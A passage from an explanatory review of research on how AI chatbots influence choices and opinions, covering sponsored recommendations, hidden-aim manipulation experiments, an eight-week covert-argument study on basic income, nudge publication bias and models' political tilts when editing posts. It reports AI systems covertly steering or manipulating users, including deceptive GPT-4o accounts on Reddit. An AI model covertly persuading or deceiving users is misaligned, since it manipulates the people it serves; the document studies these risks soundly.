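Most participants apparently cared little about their book. When the researchers offered $1 instead, about two-thirds took the money, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. It could also mean that few people in any group had a strong preference, which would have made them easy to steer. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups changed their minds and gave up the book.

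In an earlier experiment with a hypothetical purchase, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues also found a large effect (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). They had GPT-4 subtly steer participants towards one of two products, and they estimate that about 36% would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other one. About 61% noticed the steering, and it worked on them too, though less strongly.

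So far, ChatGPT seems to show ads separately from its answers rather than work them into the text. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 and promised to label them and keep them visually separate from the answer. Search Engine Land describes a study by the firm SE Ranking, which found ads on about 26% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts, always below the answer. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus have also carried or tested ads, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*.

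Models often promote a sponsor in their answers if an operator tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models given a soft instruction to favour a sponsor recommended its flight, even though it cost about twice as much. The paper also reports that, in twelve models, a user's short request for a table overcame the sponsored recommendation, possibly because a table gives every flight the same space.

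### Advice with and without a hidden aim

Giving an assistant a hidden aim can also lead people to choose badly, at least in imaginary situations. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine, for example, that they wanted a fitness tracker or had fallen out with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker that needs a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after chatting with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. In the manipulative version, hidden instructions gave the model 100 points for leading the user to a particular harmful option and none for the good one.

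In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 62% of cases with the manipulative assistant. The rate with the neutral assistant was 36% in the paper's abstract but 28% in its results section. Giving the model a list of established manipulation tactics did not raise these rates.

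A ten-turn chat gives plenty of opportunity to make arguments, so these are not effects of presentation alone. Participants also had no money at stake, and the products had no brands or reputations for them to check.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, which had no instruction to steer them, gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who received no advice. None of the differences is statistically significant, but with only about 140 people in each group, the data are compatible with the chatbot's advice having reduced donations by as much as £10.

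Participants rated the chatbot as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, so they had not dismissed it. It may have had little effect because it adapted to each person's views. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed the person's existing plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Anyone who had tested the model only by itself would have expected it to push people strongly towards giving.

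### How the evidence on nudges shrank

Nudges have been studied for longer than AI advice, and estimates of their average effect shrank sharply on reanalysis. A review of 447 effects put the average at 0.43 standard deviations (SD), according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same literature. Its corrected average was 0.04 SD, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), and another team, led by Szászi, estimated an average within 0.01 of zero.

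*Publication bias* is the tendency of journals to publish significant results and of researchers to leave other results unpublished. If a nudge raises the share of people who pay a bill on time from 50% to 51%, a trial with 1,000 people per group would reach significance only if it showed a gain of about 4.4 points or more. If journals published only such trials, every published estimate would be more than four times the true effect, even if each trial was sound. Researchers can use statistical corrections to estimate the missing results. Because nobody knows exactly how results go missing, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues averaged over several models of the process.

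A more direct approach is to find trials that no journal selected. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, assembled 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial that two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States had run. On average, these nudges increased the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which the small size of many academic trials made worse. On their estimate, the academic nudges would have averaged about 3.6 points without selective publication. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges, such as officials sending a letter instead of speaking to people in person.

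DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the government results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but those who ran nudges professionally were almost exactly right.

The government trials also count against the stronger conclusion that nudges do nothing, since 1.4 points is small but clearly above zero. Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions is meaningless, whether it is 0.43 or 0.04. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues had acknowledged in their original letter, which PsyPost quotes, that some nudges might work even if the average effect is nil. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they agreed that the variety of the studies is an important issue. Publication bias is still a problem in newer research. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026)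 found that adjusting for it removed the evidence for climate interventions that offer no financial reward.

### What this implies for results on AI

Publication bias mainly inflates results that only just reach significance, so the roughly sixfold gap between the academic and government figures for nudges is too crude a discount to apply to every AI effect. In the eBook experiment, the chatbot told to persuade beat the search page by 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. Salvi and colleagues also registered their predictions in advance and reported several that failed. Results such as the 0.14 SD shift from GPT-4o's default history summaries are more vulnerable to this bias, because a slightly different sample could have made them statistically insignificant.

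Even a statistically solid effect can shrink outside a study. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, whereas real shoppers can read reviews or go to another shop, and have more reason to do so when buying a laptop or a pension. Other differences could make the effect larger. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would promote products that suit the customer. A company could also keep testing new wordings on its users and adopt the ones that increase sales.

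Meta's AdLlama trial is the closest AI counterpart to the government nudge trials, because it measured behaviour at scale in a working product. Its 6.7% gain in clicks is similar to the 8.0% relative gain from the government nudges. It is therefore more reasonable to expect an AI system that only reorders or lightly rewords options to shift choices by a percentage point or two than by the tens of points seen in some chatbot experiments. The government trials are a poorer guide to chatbots whose operators tell them to sell, because those chatbots can ask users what they like and then adjust how they describe every alternative, which a government letter cannot do.

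## How much of this influence reaches people in ordinary use?

A chatbot can tailor its description of a set of options only if someone asks about them. In the experiments on eBooks, history summaries and writing suggestions, the researchers set the task, which ensured that participants asked. In ordinary life, someone may use a chatbot for months to plan meals and fix spreadsheets without raising the subject its operator wants to influence them on. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot, gave it a hidden aim for some users, and let 3,160 people talk to it about whatever they liked.

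### The eight-week experiment

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined got a full assistant with web search and a voice mode, and could import their preferences from another chatbot if they already used one. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

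The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert argument (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** The assistant had no such instruction, but the final survey included a chat in which another chatbot openly argued against the person's view of UBI.

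The hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted. The team chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, it appeals to people in both parties, and many everyday subjects lead to it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

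The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI (three questions) | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

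The covert effect only just reaches statistical significance. Its interval extends slightly below zero, and the result counts as significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which detects only movement in the direction argued. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.069 SD, is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The one-point change in support for a monthly payment is not distinguishable from zero.

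The team also asked one of the UBI questions every week and found no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign that an effect was growing. This counts against the idea that small effects accumulate with repeated use, at least when the messages are this brief and infrequent.

The comparison with the open conversation is somewhat uneven because the researchers measured that conversation's effect right after it ended, while a participant in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before the survey.

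### Receiving and accepting a message

According to the political scientist John Zaller, a message persuades people only if they first receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots and points out that most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to read or chat.

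The covert chatbot had serious difficulty exposing people to its message. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested questions about the economy to its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. The team estimates that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each on average, and UBI came up in about 3.4% of them.

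The assistant sometimes mentioned the topic without arguing its assigned side. When it was supposed to oppose UBI, for example, it often acknowledged the benefits first. To estimate the effect on people who received the intended message, the researchers therefore counted someone as a recipient only if a classifier judged that the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one of their conversations. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share of recipients by 51 percentage points.

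The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over everyone in the covert group. If the instruction had no effect on people who never received an argument, the whole average must come from the 51% who received one because of it. Their average shift, *e*, then follows from

0.034 = 0.51 × e, so e = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

With unrounded figures, the result is 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136), or about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. If hedged mentions also moved people a little, the true effect of a proper argument is smaller.

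### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

The covert chatbot moved people about a tenth as much as the open conversation did, for two reasons. Half of its group received no argument, which accounts for a factor of about two. The arguments also had much less effect on the people who did receive them, who moved 0.068 SD, compared with 0.36 SD in the open conversation. This accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

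One likely reason is that the AI wrote less about UBI in the covert conversations. The sentences that named UBI came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supports this explanation. Limiting the AI to messages of about 55 words instead of 294, sent at the speed of a human typist, reduced its effect on opinion by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. But the restricted AI still moved people by almost ten points, so brevity alone cannot explain a fivefold difference. People in that study spent the whole conversation on the issue, while a participant in the covert group might have been asking about a household budget when UBI came up.

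Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. About a quarter of the people who took that survey had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours. Velez and colleagues estimate that an argument moved this subgroup by 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. When they included anyone with an opening in the previous seven days, the estimate was 0.087 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others.

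The researchers also found that the effect was no larger in people predicted to give the assistant more openings for persuasion, but this is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't increase the effect. They made the predictions by running the hidden instruction on each person's conversations from before the treatment. The third of the group with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the lowest third received 0.78. If the effect were strictly proportional to the number of conversations, it would differ between the top and bottom thirds by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

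A pilot on the same platform provides the clearest evidence that the setting matters. In the third week, before the UBI treatment, the researchers gave about half of 4,423 participants an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. The rest got an assistant that gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The hidden argument moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer detectable.

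The pilot was not registered in advance, but it is one of the few tests of how long covert influence lasts, and more than half of the effect remained after three weeks. It also shows that a hidden instruction can work well when the user is already discussing the topic. The UBI experiment mainly tested whether an assistant can slip a topic into conversations about something else. The pilot is closer to the case of biased answers to questions people ask anyway, although its participants were paid to ask them.

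### What users noticed

People in the covert group rated their assistant slightly higher than people with the ordinary assistant did on trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and on feeling biased (by 0.12 SD). Each difference is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD.

The covert group was also less willing to recommend the assistant or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. All of these differences in ratings are only just statistically significant. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could lead a company to lose some users, though the evidence so far is based on what people said rather than what they did. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant as much, but the researchers were paying everyone to keep using it, so the experiment could hardly show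 whether people would leave.

A company could increase the effect by making its chatbot argue harder, but users would probably like the answers less. Researchers took 437 opening messages from conversations in which a chatbot had been told to persuade covertly, and generated a new reply to each with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. The difference came from the cases where the new reply brought up universal basic income.

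### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made covert influence easier than it would be elsewhere. Opinions on UBI should change readily, and the team expects smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. Participants also earned money for ten conversations a week, and the home page encouraged them to talk about the economy.

Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller. The assistant could bring up UBI only briefly. It worked from a system prompt alone, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade, or steer it towards slanted sources. People had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the treatment began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. Some may have been more guarded than they would be with a chatbot they had used for two years.

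Participants were more politically engaged and more Democratic than registered voters in general, which could bias the result in either direction. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the effect lasted.

The result also covers only one kind of subtle influence, in which an assistant adds arguments to a conversation. The assistant did not rewrite users' posts or summarise debates for them, and the experiment did not include people who read AI-assisted text written by others.

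### How often people raise politics with chatbots

A slant in a chatbot's political answers can influence only the people who ask political questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations between Americans and its chatbot Claude during one week in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

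At these rates, someone who had 65 conversations in eight weeks, the average in the covert group, would have about four that touched on politics in the broad sense. Most such people would have none about elections, even if election conversations were spread evenly among users. People who follow politics closely probably have more of them, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

The share of conversations affected depends heavily on how broad the tilt is. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran, so a tilt on any one of these would have reached very few people. A general lean to the left or right would affect many more answers, which would also make it easier for outside auditors to find.

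*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses an earlier release of Anthropic's data, from April and May 2026, that sorts conversations by main topic. Politics made up about half a percent of conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while almost half produced an explanation. The low rate of advice is little protection against subtle influence, since explanations can be slanted too, and the GPT-4o history summaries that moved readers' opinions contained no advice.

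Data from quiet weeks also understate political use near a vote. The same analysis found that the political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share.

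Most of those people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to want Claude's help weighing the options or deciding. Voters often know little about these contests, and in experiments one-sided information has had the clearest effects when the issue was unfamiliar. The effect of an answer given on Election Day also has only hours to fade before the person votes. A biased chatbot would therefore have more opportunity to influence votes than the average share over a year suggests.

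All these figures come from one company, whose users ask mostly about work and study, and figures for other chatbots may differ. They also count conversations rather than readers, so they leave out everyone who saw a post or press release written with a model's help.

### Comparison with expert persuaders and advertisements

Research on open persuasion shows the widest gap between what chatbots can do and what they do in ordinary use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI systems moved opinions on British policy issues further than every group of human persuaders. Their lead on a 100-point scale was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. People who had talked to an AI also gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, compared with 7p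 more for those who had talked to a canvasser.

Those results depend on paid participants who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a policy, and the researchers say these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled discussions. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation.

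Political advertising is a useful comparison because campaigns have long paid for it and researchers have tested it often. Velez and colleagues describe their covert effect as comparable to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate. They cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who ran 59 randomised experiments with advertisements and found small effects regardless of message, sender or audience.

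Studies disagree about whether an open conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than an advertisement when they pay attention to both. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. The chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both cases, and about five of those points remained a month later. Simon describes a later study in *Nature*, covering elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with an AI shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The chatbots' instructions may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues told theirs to listen, build rapport and show compassion. This resembles deep canvassing,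 a method that proved less effective for chatbots than presenting facts.

Getting people into the conversation is much harder. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot through Meta, $200 bought 55 conversations. They then ran an advertisement offering $1 to anyone who would chat, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

The researchers estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising, but their assumptions strongly favour the chatbot. They assume that it would keep its full effect in the real world, while a video would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would bring the cost of video advertising down to about $7 per vote.

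A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention in this way, because it already has users. It still has to wait for them to raise a relevant subject, and the eight-week experiment measured that part of the problem.

### The case against mass persuasion

Simon argues that making AI persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

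Researchers looking for effects outside the laboratory have found little so far. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked. This is weak evidence, since polls go wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a one-point effect.

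Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. That is two or three long conversations per thousand voters contacted. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

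Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but describes one case in which AI persuaded unpaid people. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users, though serious lies may have helped, including one account's claim to be a rape victim. The forum also removes the obstacle Simon stresses, because its members have asked for opposing arguments and are ready to read them.

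Most of this evidence concerns campaigns that argue openly and have to win people's attention. Tadepalli sets aside other routes, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. He also asks whether readers have ever seen effective AI persuasion online, but this test cannot detect subtle influence, because the people affected would not recognise it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for governments that control the development of AI, which could build their preferred narratives into the technology. Those narratives would reach people in answers to questions they were already asking.

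The other reply to the sceptics, which Velez and colleagues acknowledge, is that an average effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. They also say that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people rely on chatbots for more of their daily lives. According to Anthropic, more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. Wider use makes people more likely to receive a tilted message, though not necessarily to accept it. Voters might be more likely to accept one when they ask about an unfamiliar ballot measure than when an assistant mentions UBI in passing, but the eight-week experiment did not test that.

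## How do small shifts in individuals add up across a population?

The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment moved opinion by an average of 0.034 standard deviations. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change in their own views. People's opinions drift for unrelated reasons, such as a talk with a colleague or a story in the news, and for any one person this drift could easily be larger than the chatbot's effect. Across a large population, however, most of the drift cancels out, leaving the chatbot's effect as a shift in average opinion.

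### Why a shared bias survives averaging

Suppose that a tilt moves everyone's opinion by the same amount, b, and that unrelated events move each person i by a further random amount, e_i, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The average change among N people is

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N.

If the random amounts are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the second term is typically about s/√N. It shrinks as the population grows, while b stays the same. With s = 1 SD, random drift moves the average of 100 people by about 0.1 SD, three times as much as a tilt of 0.034 SD. With a million people, it moves the average by only about 0.001 SD, so the tilt is 34 times as large. A *shared bias* is an error or lean that is the same for everyone exposed, so it does not cancel out in the average.

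If a million people each voted by tossing a fair coin, the number of votes for heads would be within about 1,000 of half a million 95% of the time. If each coin instead came up heads 51.4% of the time, heads would get about 14,000 votes more than half.

Only influences that reach people separately cancel out like this. A scandal or a recession reaches millions of people at once, so its effect also survives averaging and competes with the effect of a tilted chatbot. Different chatbots' tilts can also partly cancel each other, unless they all lean the same way. If ten equally popular chatbots each leaned in a random direction, their average lean would typically be about a third as large as a single chatbot's.

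### Converting a shift into a share of people

When opinion moves slightly, only people close to the dividing line change sides. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of b standard deviations (SD) moves a share of Φ(b) − 0.5 across the line, where Φ(b) is the share of the curve below a point b SD above its centre. For small shifts this is about 0.4 × b, so a shift of 0.034 SD moves about 1.4% of the public. With support at 70%, fewer people are near the line, and the same shift moves 1.2% of the public. With support at 90%, it moves 0.6%.

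Velez and colleagues measured a shift of 1 percentage point on monthly payments when neutral answers are counted as votes against. This is consistent with the calculated shift of 1.4 points, but the measurement is too imprecise to confirm it.

The conversion also assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone the same way. The experiment's chatbot argued against each user's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of a basic income in opposite directions, and much of the effect would cancel in the overall level of support. A company trying to change policy would push everyone in one direction, and its success might depend on which direction that was. Opponents who heard arguments for a basic income moved by 0.057 SD, while supporters who heard arguments against it moved by 0.022 SD. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the chatbot was also less able to work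 in arguments against a basic income.

Several things would reduce the 1.4% in a real election. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 30% of voters use the tilted chatbot and 15% use a rival. The last row uses the fade rate from the researchers' social media pilot, where about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

| Situation | Net share of all voters who change sides |
|---|---|
| Every voter uses the tilted chatbot | 1.36% |
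| Only 30% of voters use it | 0.41% |
| Another 15% use a chatbot with an equal and opposite tilt | 0.20% |
| Both tilts end three weeks before the vote | 0.12% |

The table has no row for exposure because the 0.034 SD already includes the 40% of users who never saw the topic mentioned. Exposure would have been even lower without the payments and the economic news that the researchers added.

Fading effects also limit how far repeated influence can build up. The pilot's effect shrank by roughly 16% a week. If each week of tilted answers added the same amount and the total faded at that rate, the total would level off at about six times what one week adds, however long the tilt continued.

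If 0.12% of an electorate of ten million switches sides, that is about 12,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by about 24,000 votes. Most elections are not that close, but some are. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush's margin of 537 votes decided the presidency.

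### Do different models lean the same way?

If rival models leaned in opposite directions, much of their influence would cancel, as in the third row of the table. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on 13 contested topics. They told the models to improve real tweets or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts whose side was already known. The tilt is the average change in score from before to after editing.

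The models leaned in largely similar directions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, shifted tweets in favour of feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and acknowledging climate change, and against atheism. Politics alone doesn't easily explain a shift towards both Clinton and Trump. Part of the cause may be a bias towards cheerful text, since support for a person usually sounds more positive than criticism. Consistent with this, human readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more optimistic and less angry.

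These results leave out edits that moved a post to the other side of the scale, because the post's author would be unlikely to publish the edited version. In one tweet, a user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3-32B turned the tweet into praise for the power of experience, and its score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. The table shows how often two of the models moved a post to the other side.

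| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

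The classifiers make mistakes, putting only 82% of the original tweets about feminism on the correct side. Random mistakes would produce changes in both directions, which is roughly the pattern for Trump but not for feminism. But a classifier that mistook a polished, friendly tone for support would make mistakes in one direction, and no human readers checked the scores. The scores do respond to political content, since Gemma's tilt in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed when the researchers told it to support conservative views.

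Models' stated opinions imperfectly predict how they edit posts, with a correlation of 0.41 across models and topics. For example, the models gave favorable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

A tilt moves the average however opinion is split. The exaggeration that Röttger and colleagues found, in which AI made writers on both sides seem more extreme, can leave it unchanged. If editing pushed every writer's apparent position five points further from the middle, a public split 50–50 would look more divided, but its average would stay the same. With a 60–40 split, the average would move one point towards the majority. Changing models would not have helped much in either study. Whenever two of the three models that Röttger and colleagues tested both distorted an impression significantly, they distorted it in the same direction.

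### The AI as an invisible neighbour

People who read a tilted post may go on to write posts of their own, which the AI edits in turn. To study this loop, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and at each step person i's opinion becomes

x_i(t+1) = λ · x_i(0) + (1 − λ) · Σ_j W_ij · y_j(t).

Here x_i(0) is the person's starting opinion and λ is their *stubbornness*, the weight they keep giving to it. W_ij is the strength of person j's influence on them, and these strengths add up to 1. Finally, y_j(t) is person j's opinion as it appears in the post after editing. In the simplest version, the AI changes every opinion x to

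y = m · x + (1 − m) · ν.

m sets how much of the original opinion editing keeps, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the AI's *neutral point*, the opinion that editing leaves unchanged. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, editing moves a post at 0.40 to 0.46 and a post at 0.90 to 0.86.

Putting the second equation into the first, with stubbornness at 0.3, shows that each person's opinion is 30% their own starting opinion, 56% the real opinions of the people they follow and 14% the number 0.7. The AI acts like an extra acquaintance who gets 14% of everyone's attention and, unlike a real acquaintance, never moves from an opinion of 0.7. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it an "invisible neighbor".

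If the average starting opinion is 0.40, one round of AI editing raises the average opinion in posts to 0.46. This 0.06 increase is the *one-off bias*, B = (1 − m) × (ν − average starting opinion) = 0.2 × 0.3. Readers give 70% of their weight to what they read, so their average opinion rises to 0.442 after one step. Their next posts start from 0.442, and the AI edits those too. Readers' average opinion rises to 0.466, 0.479 and 0.486 over the next three steps, and eventually settles at about 0.495.

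The researchers proved a formula for the total shift. It assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person has as much influence on others, in total, as others have on them:

total shift = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.14) ≈ 1.59, and 1.59 × 0.06 ≈ 0.095. The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Average opinion after settling |
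|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.593 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.450 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.424 |

When people give at least half the weight to their own starting opinion, the network shrinks the one-off bias. The average also never goes past the neutral point. This AI would lower the opinions of a group of friends who are around 0.9, because 0.9 is above 0.7.

A larger multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a larger shift. With stubbornness at 0.1 and a much fainter tilt (m = 0.98), the multiplier rises to 7.6, but the one-off bias is only 0.006, so the total shift is under 0.05. The stronger tilt in the table has a multiplier of 3.21 and moves the average by 0.19.

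### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on part of the real Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits, and had the AI edit only some users' posts. In the simulation of opinion on abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour. Average opinion stayed on the "against" side without AI, and moved towards "in favour" as more people used the AI. Opinion generally shifted more on topics where Gemma had a stronger tilt. Results on Facebook and Google Plus networks were similar.

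With 60% of users adopting the AI, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest ratio among many combinations of settings. In the straight-line formula, a multiplier of 8.9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give roughly 90% or more of the weight to what they read from others. The fitted curves may not follow the formula exactly, but the shift in them also grew as people became less stubborn.

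The relationship between stubbornness and the shift in average opinion changed when the researchers let stubbornness vary over time. In this version, people became less stubborn as the posts they read moved further from their starting opinion. The more strongly they reacted in this way, the less the average moved towards the AI's side. It still moved in that direction, but the size of the shift evidently depends on details of human behaviour that nobody has measured on a platform.

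Another difficulty is that the scores measure a classifier's confidence that a text is in favour, not the strength of anyone's opinion. Two equally committed people would get different scores if one wrote a vague post and the other a clear one. An increase of 0.06 on this scale therefore can't be converted into standard deviations of opinion or into votes.

In the model, readers also take an edited post as the author's real opinion and give it the same weight as any other. Real readers may give it more. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author, and they entrusted 1.56p more to authors with AI help. The model also leaves out any effect of the editing on the author, although such an effect appeared in the autocomplete experiments. Both omissions could make the simulated shifts too small. But the simulated users also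 keep posting about the same topic and never stop using the AI, which could make the shifts too large.

### How far influence spread on Facebook

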